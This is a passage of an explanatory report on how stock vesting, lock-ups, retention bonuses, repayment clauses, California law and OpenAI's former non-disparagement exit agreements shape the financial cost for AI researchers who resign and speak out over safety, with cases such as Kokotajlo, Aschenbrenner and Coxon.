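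MarketWatch expects the price to fall as the releases bring more shares to market. If so, staff and former staff will sell their next 35% after the market has absorbed 1.3 billion shares from other holders.

### Selling on a schedule, and selling with inside knowledge

In July 2026, Anthropic was considering a further restriction that would have made every employee sell shares through a pre-arranged plan, according to a report by The Information that 董 relays in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Such plans are called 10b5-1 plans, after the American securities rule that provides for them. The holder fixes the dates, amounts and prices of her sales while she has no inside information. The sales then go ahead whatever she learns later, which gives her a defence against a charge of insider trading.

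Listed companies usually let most employees trade company stock freely during a window of a few weeks after each earnings report. Compulsory trading plans for ordinary staff would be almost unprecedented at a large company. A count by the law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans.

Anthropic considered the idea because it would spread sales over time, reducing their effect on the share price, and would let the company keep sharing information freely with its staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gives employees long talks twice a month, and the more they know about the business, the more easily one of them could trade on information investors don't have. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said that more companies were considering wider use of the plans, though employees would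 lose the freedom to trade when they wish.

Anthropic had not made a decision when the report came out, and by early December there was no sign that it had adopted the proposal. If it did, a researcher who decided to resign could not speed up her stock sales to fund her departure. American rules also require a waiting period between setting up a selling plan and the first sale under it. But a plan she had set up a year earlier might have given her steady cash by the time she wanted to leave. The effect on former employees would depend on whether the obligation ended with the job.

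Insider-trading law still applies after an employee leaves, which can make it difficult for someone who resigns over safety to sell her shares. Suppose a researcher resigns because she knows of a serious failure in an unreleased model. If investors don't know about the failure and would care, she may not lawfully sell while it stays secret. If she sold first and published her warning afterwards, she could appear to have traded on it. She can wait to sell until the information is public or out of date or, if her duty of confidentiality allows, speak first and sell at whatever price follows. A colleague who resigns because she objects in general to building such systems, and knows no secret that would move the price, does not have this problem.

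### Cash in hand and stock still held

The chance to sell stock has two opposite effects on a possible protester. The first is that cash makes it easier to leave. A researcher who has sold $8 million of stock no longer needs her salary and can afford to work for a nonprofit, campaign without pay or spend a year in a dispute with her former employer. Her unvested stock is worth as much as before, but losing it no longer threatens her way of life.

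36氪 notes that founders have traditionally resisted large stock sales by staff before a listing, for fear that rich employees would work less hard. It argues that OpenAI allowed them anyway because rivals such as Meta were offering enormous pay, and employees who had never received cash for their stock would be easier to lure away. Wilson likewise presents the sales as a way to relieve frustrated staff. A tender offer may keep an employee who was tempted by a better-paid job, but it may also free someone who was staying only for the money.

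Once an employee has left, any stock she still holds gives her a financial reason not to criticize the company. If she owns 90,000 shares and her criticism takes 5% off a price of $83, she loses about $370,000. A single letter is unlikely to cause such a loss. Anthropic's price fell in late November along with other technology stocks, and Tangermann points to inflation figures and new tariffs among the causes. One critic's effect on the price would be hard to detect among movements like these.

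A successful campaign could cost a former employee far more. If she persuades legislators to delay the most advanced models, the company may lose a large part of its value, and her shares would fall too. Her stake gives her a mild reason to argue for modest rules over strict ones, whether she notices it or not. It also makes her more believable if she argues for strict rules anyway and says publicly what she holds. Selling everything would remove the conflict of interest, but a lock-up may prevent that for a year, probably including the months after her resignation when journalists most want to talk to her.

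An employee's shares are unlikely to give her much influence as an owner. According to Anthropic's registration statement, each Class A share has one vote, but the founders' special share has 50.1% of the voting power on general matters. The company also planned to issue employees a separate class of stock with no economic value and votes on only a few subjects.

A listing removes one source of pressure on former employees. A former Anthropic employee who criticizes the company can sell her shares on Nasdaq once her lock-up ends, without needing an invitation. OpenAI had not listed as of late November 2026, so its former employees still relied on the company to include them in its next share sale.

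## Retention bonuses, repayment clauses and the law of forfeiture

A company that fears losing particular people can offer them a retention bonus on top of their salary and stock. The simplest kind is a deferred payment, which the company promises now and pays later, in one go or in instalments, to those who are still employed. Anyone who resigns forfeits whatever is not yet due. The company can instead make a special stock grant with its own vesting schedule, and an employee who leaves forfeits the unvested part, as with any other grant. Or it can pay the money immediately and have the employee agree to return some of it if she leaves early. Taking back money already paid is called a clawback, and the contract term that allows it is a repayment clause.

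### Awards at OpenAI, Google and Apple

On the eve of GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a Slack message that about 1,000 of them, roughly a third of the full-time workforce, would get bonuses. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* reports that top researchers would receive mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay the bonuses quarterly for two years, in cash, company stock or both, according to Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees*. A recipient who resigned would presumably forfeit the remaining payments.

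The size of the largest awards is uncertain. Mezha credits its account to The Verge, and NDTV gives matching figures, so both probably come from the same report. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's retention bonuses at up to $1.5 million. The two sets of figures may describe different awards, or one may be wrong.

Even at the lower figure of $1.5 million, an award pays $187,500 a quarter, half the average stock pay that Fore reports, which works out to $375,000 a quarter. A $5 million award pays $625,000 a quarter. If payment began in autumn 2025, recipients had received about five of the eight payments by December 2026, and someone with a $5 million award still had nearly $1.9 million to lose.

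The awards went to researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Safety staff are probably among the most likely to resign in protest, and the awards made resigning more expensive for them. Nothing indicates that OpenAI intended this. Altman cited competition for talent, and colleagues with no connection to safety got the same kind of award. But a researcher who leaves to campaign for regulation still forfeits her bonus, even if it was meant to stop her from joining Meta.

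Google had earlier used special stock for the same purpose. Victor, in *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab*, reported that selected researchers at Google DeepMind received restricted stock worth up to millions of dollars each, while Google was cutting jobs elsewhere. The newsletter Ben's Bites adds that the grants went to people working on the Gemini model and vested in one year instead of the usual four. A shorter schedule gives researchers a stronger reason to stay, but only until the grant has fully vested. If a $2 million grant vests quarterly over one year, a researcher earns $500,000 for each quarter of service, compared with $125,000 if it vests over four years.

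Apple made similar but smaller awards in 2026, to hardware designers rather than AI researchers. MacRumors' *Apple Gives iPhone Designers Bonuses Up to $400K to Counter OpenAI Poaching* (2026) reports that members of the iPhone design team received RSUs worth $200,000 to $400,000, vesting over four years. 9to5Mac quotes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and other companies were offering some Apple engineers about $1 million a year in stock. Apple's award was worth at most about $100,000 a year, so it could hardly have kept anyone who had such an offer and cared only about money. It would matter more to a designer who wanted to resign without another job.

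Companies have little reason to announce awards like these, and OpenAI's became known through an internal message. AI companies may well have made other such awards in 2026 that never became public.

### Forfeiting $937,500 and owing $937,500

Suppose an AI company promises a researcher $1.5 million in eight equal quarterly payments. If she resigns after the third payment, she has received $562,500 and forfeits the other $937,500.

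Suppose instead that the company pays her the whole $1.5 million on the first day, and she agrees to return it in proportion to the time left in the two years. If she resigns after three quarters, five-eighths of the period remains, so she owes $937,500 and keeps $562,500. Before tax, she ends up with the same amount as under the quarterly bonus, and she has had the use of the full sum in the meantime. The repayable bonus is still likely to discourage her more from resigning.

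One reason is that she may have spent the money. If she put $900,000 towards a house, she would have to sell or borrow to repay the company, just as her salary stopped. With the quarterly bonus, she doesn't need any cash to resign.

Tax makes the shortage worse. At a 37% federal rate, she paid $555,000 in tax on the bonus and took home $945,000. If the contract requires her to repay the pre-tax amount, repaying $937,500 leaves her with $7,500. American tax law generally lets people who repay income in a later year recover the tax they paid on it, about $347,000 in her case, but she has to claim it on her tax return and may wait a year or more for the money. Some employers avoid this problem by asking only for the after-tax amount.

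People also tend to mind losing money they already have more than missing out on the same amount, which psychologists call loss aversion. A researcher who could accept missing next spring's payment might find it much harder to repay a bonus to the company she is about to denounce. The difference is probably smaller for unvested shares, because an employee who sees their value on a screen every morning may already think of them as hers.

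The company can withhold a future payment simply by not paying, but to collect a debt it has to ask for the money and perhaps sue, which would look bad if the debtor had just accused it of recklessness. But it could offer to waive the debt if she kept quiet, and then speaking out would cost her $937,500 even after she had left.

She could avoid the worst of this by keeping enough money aside for the tax and the possible repayment until the two years are over. Someone with other savings would also find the debt easier to repay.

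### Why unvested pay is not yet earned

American courts have generally treated conditional pay as unearned until the employee meets the condition, so an employee who resigns before then can lawfully lose it. This generally applies even to an employee who leaves halfway through a vesting period, though she has done half the work and might reasonably think that she has earned half the stock.

California's main authority is *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), decided by the state's Supreme Court. David Schachter was a stockbroker at Smith Barney, which later became part of Citigroup. The firm let employees take 5% to 25% of their pay as restricted stock, priced at a 25% discount to the market. Restricted stock, unlike an RSU, consists of actual shares, which the employee can't sell until they vest. The shares vested after two years. Employees who resigned before then, or whom the firm dismissed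 for cause, lost both the shares and the pay they had given up for them.

Schachter chose to take 5% of his pay in stock. He received 82 shares in two batches and resigned in March 1996, before either batch vested. He conceded that the firm could lawfully keep the shares, but he wanted the pay he had given up for them. California employers must pay all earned wages within 72 hours of a resignation made without notice, and employees can't waive that right.

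The court ruled against him. It agreed that restricted stock was a form of wages, but held that the firm had already paid him everything he had earned. He had received his cash salary, the right to vote the shares and collect dividends, and a right to own the shares outright if he completed two years' service, which he chose not to do. The lower court, whose reasoning the Supreme Court adopted on this point, had presumed that he weighed "economic and noneconomic reasons" before leaving. An objection of conscience would be a noneconomic reason, and there is no sign in the judgment that it would have changed the result.

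Schachter also argued that he should receive stock in proportion to the time he had served, as Californians do with unused vacation pay. The court answered that vacation pay rewards work already done, while the stock plan was meant to induce him to stay. This distinction is less convincing for AI researchers who are paid mostly in stock, because much of that stock must be payment for the work they do each month, whatever the company calls it. But the court expressly limited the vacation rule to vacation pay, so a researcher would struggle to extend it to her stock.

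In most other respects, a researcher who resigned over safety would have a weaker claim than Schachter did. He had given up salary for his shares, while she would normally receive RSUs on top of her salary. However, RSUs usually carry no votes until the company delivers the shares, so she would not have received the same immediate benefits as he did. The court's main point, that conditional pay is earned only when the condition is met, still applies equally to RSUs, options and deferred bonuses. Seyfarth's *California Supreme Court Upholds IRC §83 Restricted Stock Plans* (2009), a law firm's note, points out that the decision was unanimous and upheld a form of pay widely used in technology and finance.

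If the firm had dismissed him without cause, he would still have lost the shares under the plan, but he would have got back the pay he had put into them, without interest. The court linked this to the general principle of contract law that one side may not stop the other from completing a bargain and then refuse to pay. It cited guidance from the state's labour standards agency that an employee dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to at least a proportionate share of a promised bonus.

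If the invented researcher's $1.5 million were due in one payment after two years and the company dismissed her without cause after nine months, she might therefore recover about $562,500. She would get nothing if she resigned on the same day. Unvested stock would probably be harder to recover, because stock agreements usually state that vesting stops when the job ends, whatever the reason.

### When a resignation counts as a dismissal

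A researcher who has resigned may want a court to treat her as if the company had dismissed her. Courts can do this under the doctrine of constructive discharge, when conditions at work were so bad that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave. In California, the employee must also show that the employer deliberately created those conditions or knowingly allowed them to continue. The state's Supreme Court set out this test in Turner v. Anheuser-Busch (1994) and held that illegal conduct in a workplace does not by itself make conditions intolerable.

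An objection to a company's strategy will rarely meet the test, because the test concerns the employee's working conditions. A researcher who believes, even correctly, that her employer is building a dangerous model may still have good colleagues, interesting work and rising pay. A court would ask whether a reasonable employee in her position would have felt compelled to resign, and the company could point to the many colleagues who stayed.

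An employee who resigns in protest would have a better case for constructive discharge if managers harassed her after she objected, or told her to either sign a false safety report or leave. Whistleblower statutes might help her too. Even then, proving constructive discharge would establish only that the company had in effect dismissed her. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so she would also have to show that the dismissal was unlawful or that her bonus agreement protected people dismissed without cause.

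### California's limits on repayment clauses

Many companies in California used to offer retention bonuses that they could claw back if the worker left before a set date, according to Akin Gump's *California's Assembly Bill 692 Restricting Many So-Called Stay-or-Pay Employment Contract Terms*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) restricts such repayment terms in contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. Under the law, a contract can't require a worker to pay a debt because her job has ended, let the employer start or resume collecting a debt for that reason, or charge her a penalty, fee or cost for leaving. Morgan Lewis' *California Bans Stay-or-Pay Employment Clauses* (2025) calls it the most comprehensive law of its kind and notes that New York was considering similar legislation.

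There are five exceptions. Four cover government loan repayment and forgiveness programmes, tuition for certain outside degrees, approved apprenticeships, and contracts for renting, financing or buying a home. The other allows repayable bonuses "at the outset of employment" if they are not tied to specific job performance and the agreement meets all of these conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
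- The employer tells the worker that she may consult a lawyer, and gives her at least five business days to do so.
- The amount she must repay falls in proportion to the time served, carries no interest, and reaches zero within two years.
- She can choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead, with no obligation to repay it.
- She has to repay only if she leaves purely by her own choice or the employer dismisses her for misconduct.

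Cooley's *Action Required for Many Employers as New California Law Restricts Sign-On Bonuses* (2025) concludes that most sign-on bonuses with a clawback will be unlawful unless employers restructure them to fit this exception. A retention bonus for an existing employee appears not to qualify, because the company does not pay it at the start of the job.

If the invented researcher was already an employee when she signed for the $1.5 million in 2026, the repayment clause appears to be void, and she could resign after nine months and keep all of it. If she signed in December 2025, the new law would not help her, and she could owe $937,500. A new hire whose agreement met all the conditions would owe the same amount, even if she resigned over safety. If the company had forced her out, she could argue that leaving was not purely her own choice.

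A new hire who chose to receive the money later would owe nothing if she resigned in protest after three quarters, but she would also receive none of the $1.5 million unless her agreement provided for partial payment. If she took the money at once, she could keep $562,500 before tax. Someone who thinks she might resign early is better off taking the bonus immediately and leaving the repayable part unspent.

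A worker can sue over an unlawful clause on her own behalf or for others in the same position. The employer is liable for her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $5,000 minimum is trivial compared with a researcher's bonus, so the main benefit to a researcher is that the clause is void.

Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) advises employers to revise their offer letters and employment agreements. Many can simply pay bonuses later instead of upfront. The law almost certainly still allows deferred bonuses and unvested stock, because an employee who leaves owes nothing and only misses a payment she has not yet earned. The costs listed in the law are charges such as quit fees and the expense of hiring a replacement, which weakens a researcher's argument that losing $12.5 million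 in unvested stock is a "cost" of leaving. Schachter also makes it hard to describe unvested stock as something the company has taken from her.

If a company switched from repayable to quarterly bonuses, its researchers would no longer risk going into debt by leaving, but one who resigned after three quarters would still forfeit $937,500. The company would have much more trouble defending a new contract that made departing researchers return shares they already owned, because the law defines debt to include personal property as well as money.

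## Vested stock made conditional on silence: OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they would lose stock they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. Signers also promised not to tell anyone about the agreement, so few outsiders knew of it until 17 May, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Five days later, Vox published her second article, along with the main documents.

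### What departing staff had to sign

At the time, OpenAI's employees held profit participation units, which a separate holding company administered. Under that company's incorporation documents, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that happened in the job, so an employee who noticed the condition when joining could easily have taken it for a formality.

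OpenAI's release went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes the wording. It was posted on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. Signers promised never to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised not to interfere with its relationships with investors, suppliers and staff, and to keep the terms secret forever. Anyone who broke these promises would owe OpenAI for the resulting damage, with no upper limit.

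According to the post, the interference clause could be read as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the company's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the agreement, thought the clause covered only attempts to steal business relationships. Even under his interpretation, the ban on disparagement was permanent.

In return, signers got only the right to keep units that had already vested. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and it is doubtful that OpenAI did. Its best defence would probably have been to argue, as in Schachter, that employees have not earned conditional pay until they meet every condition, and that signing the release was one of the conditions. But these employees had finished the required service, and OpenAI itself called the units vested. The question apparently never reached a court.

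Since at least 2017, when it was a nonprofit, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there that year, had no equity, so his agreement contained no threat to take it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the threat to take vested units dated from 2019.

### Seven days to decide

The incorporation documents allowed 60 days, but Vox found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them and was told that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

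Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a milder view from a lawyer who drafts employment agreements. This lawyer thought much of OpenAI's conduct was standard practice, but called a seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI extended the deadline when people pushed back.

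One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

OpenAI's incorporation documents also let it reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and buy back a former employee's units at fair market value. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, CNBC found that employees had been telling the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted. Former staff asked whether OpenAI could therefore take the units for nothing. The company answered that it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

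### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and on forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. He understood from the exit papers and his correspondence with the company that he would lose his vested units unless he signed within 60 days.

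In a statement that June, he wrote that he and his wife had thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign. The company accepted his decision.

Kokotajlo wrote on 11 May that the equity he gave up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He posted this in a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, a user who wanted to raise money for him. When another user asked what the figure meant, he clarified that he was giving up $85 for every $15 the family had left, which would make the equity worth more than five times everything else they owned. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He wanted to be able to criticize the company in future, but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

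Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* puts Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. The equity was about 85% of his family's wealth, so the lower figure would leave them roughly $300,000. It would also put their total wealth at about $2 million, so TIME's figure may be that total rather than the equity alone, though the match could be a coincidence.

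Kokotajlo appears to have kept the stock. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first article, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises employees of AI companies. The company later wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo without charge, referred to the "restoration" of his equity.

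OpenAI may have had nothing to restore. Kokotajlo left in April, so the 60 days could not have run out before 31 May, and OpenAI had already backed down by then. That would explain how the company could truthfully deny cancelling anyone's units even though he had spent weeks believing that his were gone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes him as having gambled the money, which is more accurate than saying he lost it. If he still holds the stock, it is probably worth several times more today, since OpenAI's valuation has risen from about $80 billion to $852 billion.

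### OpenAI's response

After the first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled current or former employees' vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. Piper's sources considered this a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the statement reflected reality.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology the next day. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

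On 22 May the company also said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from the promises they had already made, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. Piper wrote that the exceptions included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the OpenAI staff who had left to found Anthropic.

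### What the executives had signed

Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to square with the documents that Vox obtained.

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Cancellation of vested units after 60 days without a release; company control over who may sell | Sam Altman |
| Separation letter | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
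| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman may have signed the incorporation papers without reading them closely enough to notice the clauses. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, but did not get a direct answer.

Kwon's position was harder to defend. The separation letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Yet he told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed. Staff who handled departures must have known about the condition, since they cited it in emails to people who hesitated.

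According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it noticed the problem with the terms in February 2024 and began updating the documents in April. But Piper found the same kind of terms in papers dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap, so OpenAI was still using them at least two months after it says it noticed the problem.

### Who refused and who got a release

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the exit agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released from the terms. A few others, including Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, said the terms had never bound them, though it is unclear whether each had refused to sign or had never been offered the agreement. In *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, the whistleblower law firm KKC says it represented anonymous clients who broke their agreements or refused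 their vested equity to speak. Kokotajlo may therefore have been only the first to refuse publicly.

The post proposed that former employees who were free to criticize OpenAI say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative. Schlatter's experience shows why so few had done this. OpenAI emailed him a release from the non-disparagement term, but he noticed he was still barred from revealing that the term existed. He asked for permission to mention it, and the company gave it.

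The emails also differed. OpenAI told Schlatter that it was releasing him. William Saunders, who had worked on its safety research, quoted the company as saying it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves open the possibility of enforcing it later. Beth Barnes, who went on to run the AI evaluation organisation METR, noted that her agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, and she doubted that an informal email had much legal force.

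Even so, most signers were probably released. Piper commented under the post that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. Those who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but could get a release by asking. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change all told her later that OpenAI had released them.

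### Paying to leave and paying to speak

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI in early 2024 had $2 million in unvested units and $3 million in vested ones. Resigning would cost her the $2 million whether or not she signed the exit agreement. If she refused to sign so that she remained free to speak, she would also risk losing the $3 million.

Keeping the freedom to speak costs longer-serving staff the most, because more of their stock has vested. A recent hire loses little by refusing to sign, but a researcher who has been there for five years could lose far more, and she probably also knows more that the public would want to hear.

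The agreement could also silence people who had no complaint when they left. Someone moving to a university might see no reason to risk $3 million for the freedom to criticize OpenAI when she didn't expect to use it. If a scandal at the company two years later made her want to speak, she would already have promised not to. Kokotajlo was unusual in being willing to give up his equity to keep that freedom before he knew what he wanted to say.

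The threat could work without OpenAI cancelling anyone's units. If the researcher thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the company would cancel hers, refusing to sign would cost her an expected $300,000, plus legal fees, and she had a week to find a lawyer. She also couldn't easily learn what had happened to others, because those who had signed couldn't discuss it. If nearly everyone signs, a company has almost no occasion to cancel anything. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could therefore be true and still show little about how many people the threat had silenced.

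Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. A company can violate a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, even if it never enforces the agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's agreements were illegal, but AIWI knows of no public action in response.

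### How much silence the agreements bought

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, and outsiders spent days guessing why. Piper attributed the general silence of former staff to the exit agreement. Leike criticized the company's priorities publicly on the morning of 17 May, before her article came out, so the threat of losing equity evidently did not stop everyone.

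Barnes, who had signed, wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had sold all of it the previous year to avoid a conflict of interest. She thought signing probably had some effect because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word. In her experience, former staff held back more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to appear neutral.

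Her account is one person's, and people the threat silenced are less likely to have written about it. But she is surely right about confidentiality. Kokotajlo gave up his claim to the stock and still could not speak with complete freedom, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Many former employees had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including at government institutes, where they might have to judge OpenAI's models. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* argued that the public could not trust such judgments from people under a secret promise not to criticize the company. Hilton replied that people in these jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to seem partisan, and that several of the jobs require them to give up their stock anyway. He agreed that OpenAI should never have used the agreements so widely. His reply doesn't fully answer the worry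 about secrecy, because an evaluator bound by a secret agreement can't tell readers about it, as she could if she owned OpenAI stock, so they can't take it into account.

### Stock and severance offered for a signature

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in early 2024, shortly before his vesting cliff, so he had no vested units to lose. He said in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that the company still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed. He refused, saying that "freedom is priceless".

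The reason for his dismissal is disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, an accusation he denies. He says the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because it had already warned him over a security memo he sent to the board. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI timed the dismissal to gain leverage over him, but there is no direct evidence of this.

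Aschenbrenner thought that tying vested equity to a signature was "pretty rough" but that a severance agreement might be different. In a severance agreement, a company offers a departing employee something she isn't otherwise owed, so refusing leaves her no worse off than if the company had offered nothing. She may still feel great pressure to accept, especially if she lost her job without warning.

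Buying silence this way is also expensive. If OpenAI had offered 500 departing employees as much as it offered Aschenbrenner, it would have given away nearly $500 million in stock. By threatening to take away units that people already held, it could ask everyone for the same promise at almost no cost.

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. After public discussion of the terms in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first article. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Nothing suggests that Anthropic ever threatened to take vested stock. But before the change, some people there had also accepted money in exchange for not criticizing the company,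 and outsiders could not tell who they were.

### What the companies' policies say now

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognizes their right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI warns that the protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise rather than a legal obligation, and that the policy doesn't clearly separate investigations from the company's lawyers and executives.

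AIWI reported that, as of January 2026, Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it in full. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored seven.

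These assurances mainly protect people who report a safety concern. A former employee who wants to call the company's strategy reckless in a newspaper depends more on the company having dropped non-disparagement terms altogether, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have done in their standard agreements. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had published no such assurances for whistleblowers, so outsiders cannot tell what their former researchers are free to say.

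## Researchers who gave up unvested stock, and what the sacrifice proves

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before any of his stock had vested, so he had no Anthropic stock to protect when he criticized the company. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pre-training, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

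### What Coxon lost and kept

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first stock would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He forfeited the whole grant, whose value is not public.

Waiting two more months, until the vesting date, would have saved only a small part of his grant. If it vested over the usual four years, he would have owned an eighth of it at six months and forfeited the rest by resigning then. On a hypothetical grant of $4 million, the wait would have saved him $500,000.

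He also had to decide without knowing what the stock would fetch. The day after the researcher's post, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By the close on 24 November, the share price had slipped just below the offer price, to $81.91 (Novaknown, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026), but it later rose again. The expectations of early September matter more for judging his motives than any of these prices.

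As far as anyone has reported, no rival company compensated Coxon for the stock he forfeited by leaving Anthropic. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, and then quit the industry. He had been at OpenAI for less than three years, so he probably forfeited some unvested stock there as well. If Anthropic's grant was partly meant to replace that stock, he gave up the replacement too.

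He still owned vested OpenAI stock when he spoke to Mills. The amount is not public either, but it could be large given OpenAI's average stock pay.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners in overseeing its models. He did not accuse the company of hiding anything. In his post he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

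### The conversation at Stanford

On 9 November, around the time his first Anthropic stock would have vested, Coxon discussed his views with the political scientist Rob Reich before about 200 people at Stanford. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he said AI companies talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, and an international body to enforce the limit by monitoring chips.

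Coxon did not seem to enjoy his new role. He called political activism "kind of cringe" and said it was a shame to have to do it. Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve all the problems. Coxon said that ideally he would, but it looked as though people would have to solve them themselves.

He also doubted that his resignation had achieved enough, though his post had made him famous. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said. When Reich asked what careers students should consider, he replied that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own improvement. He had just left one of those companies, but his advice suggests he thought some people could still do useful work there.

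### Other departures in 2026

Several other researchers left AI companies in 2026 and published their reasons, but far less is known about their pay. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* covers two departures in the same week of February. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times and compared the company's direction to Facebook's. The article does not mention how long either had worked at their company or what stock they held.

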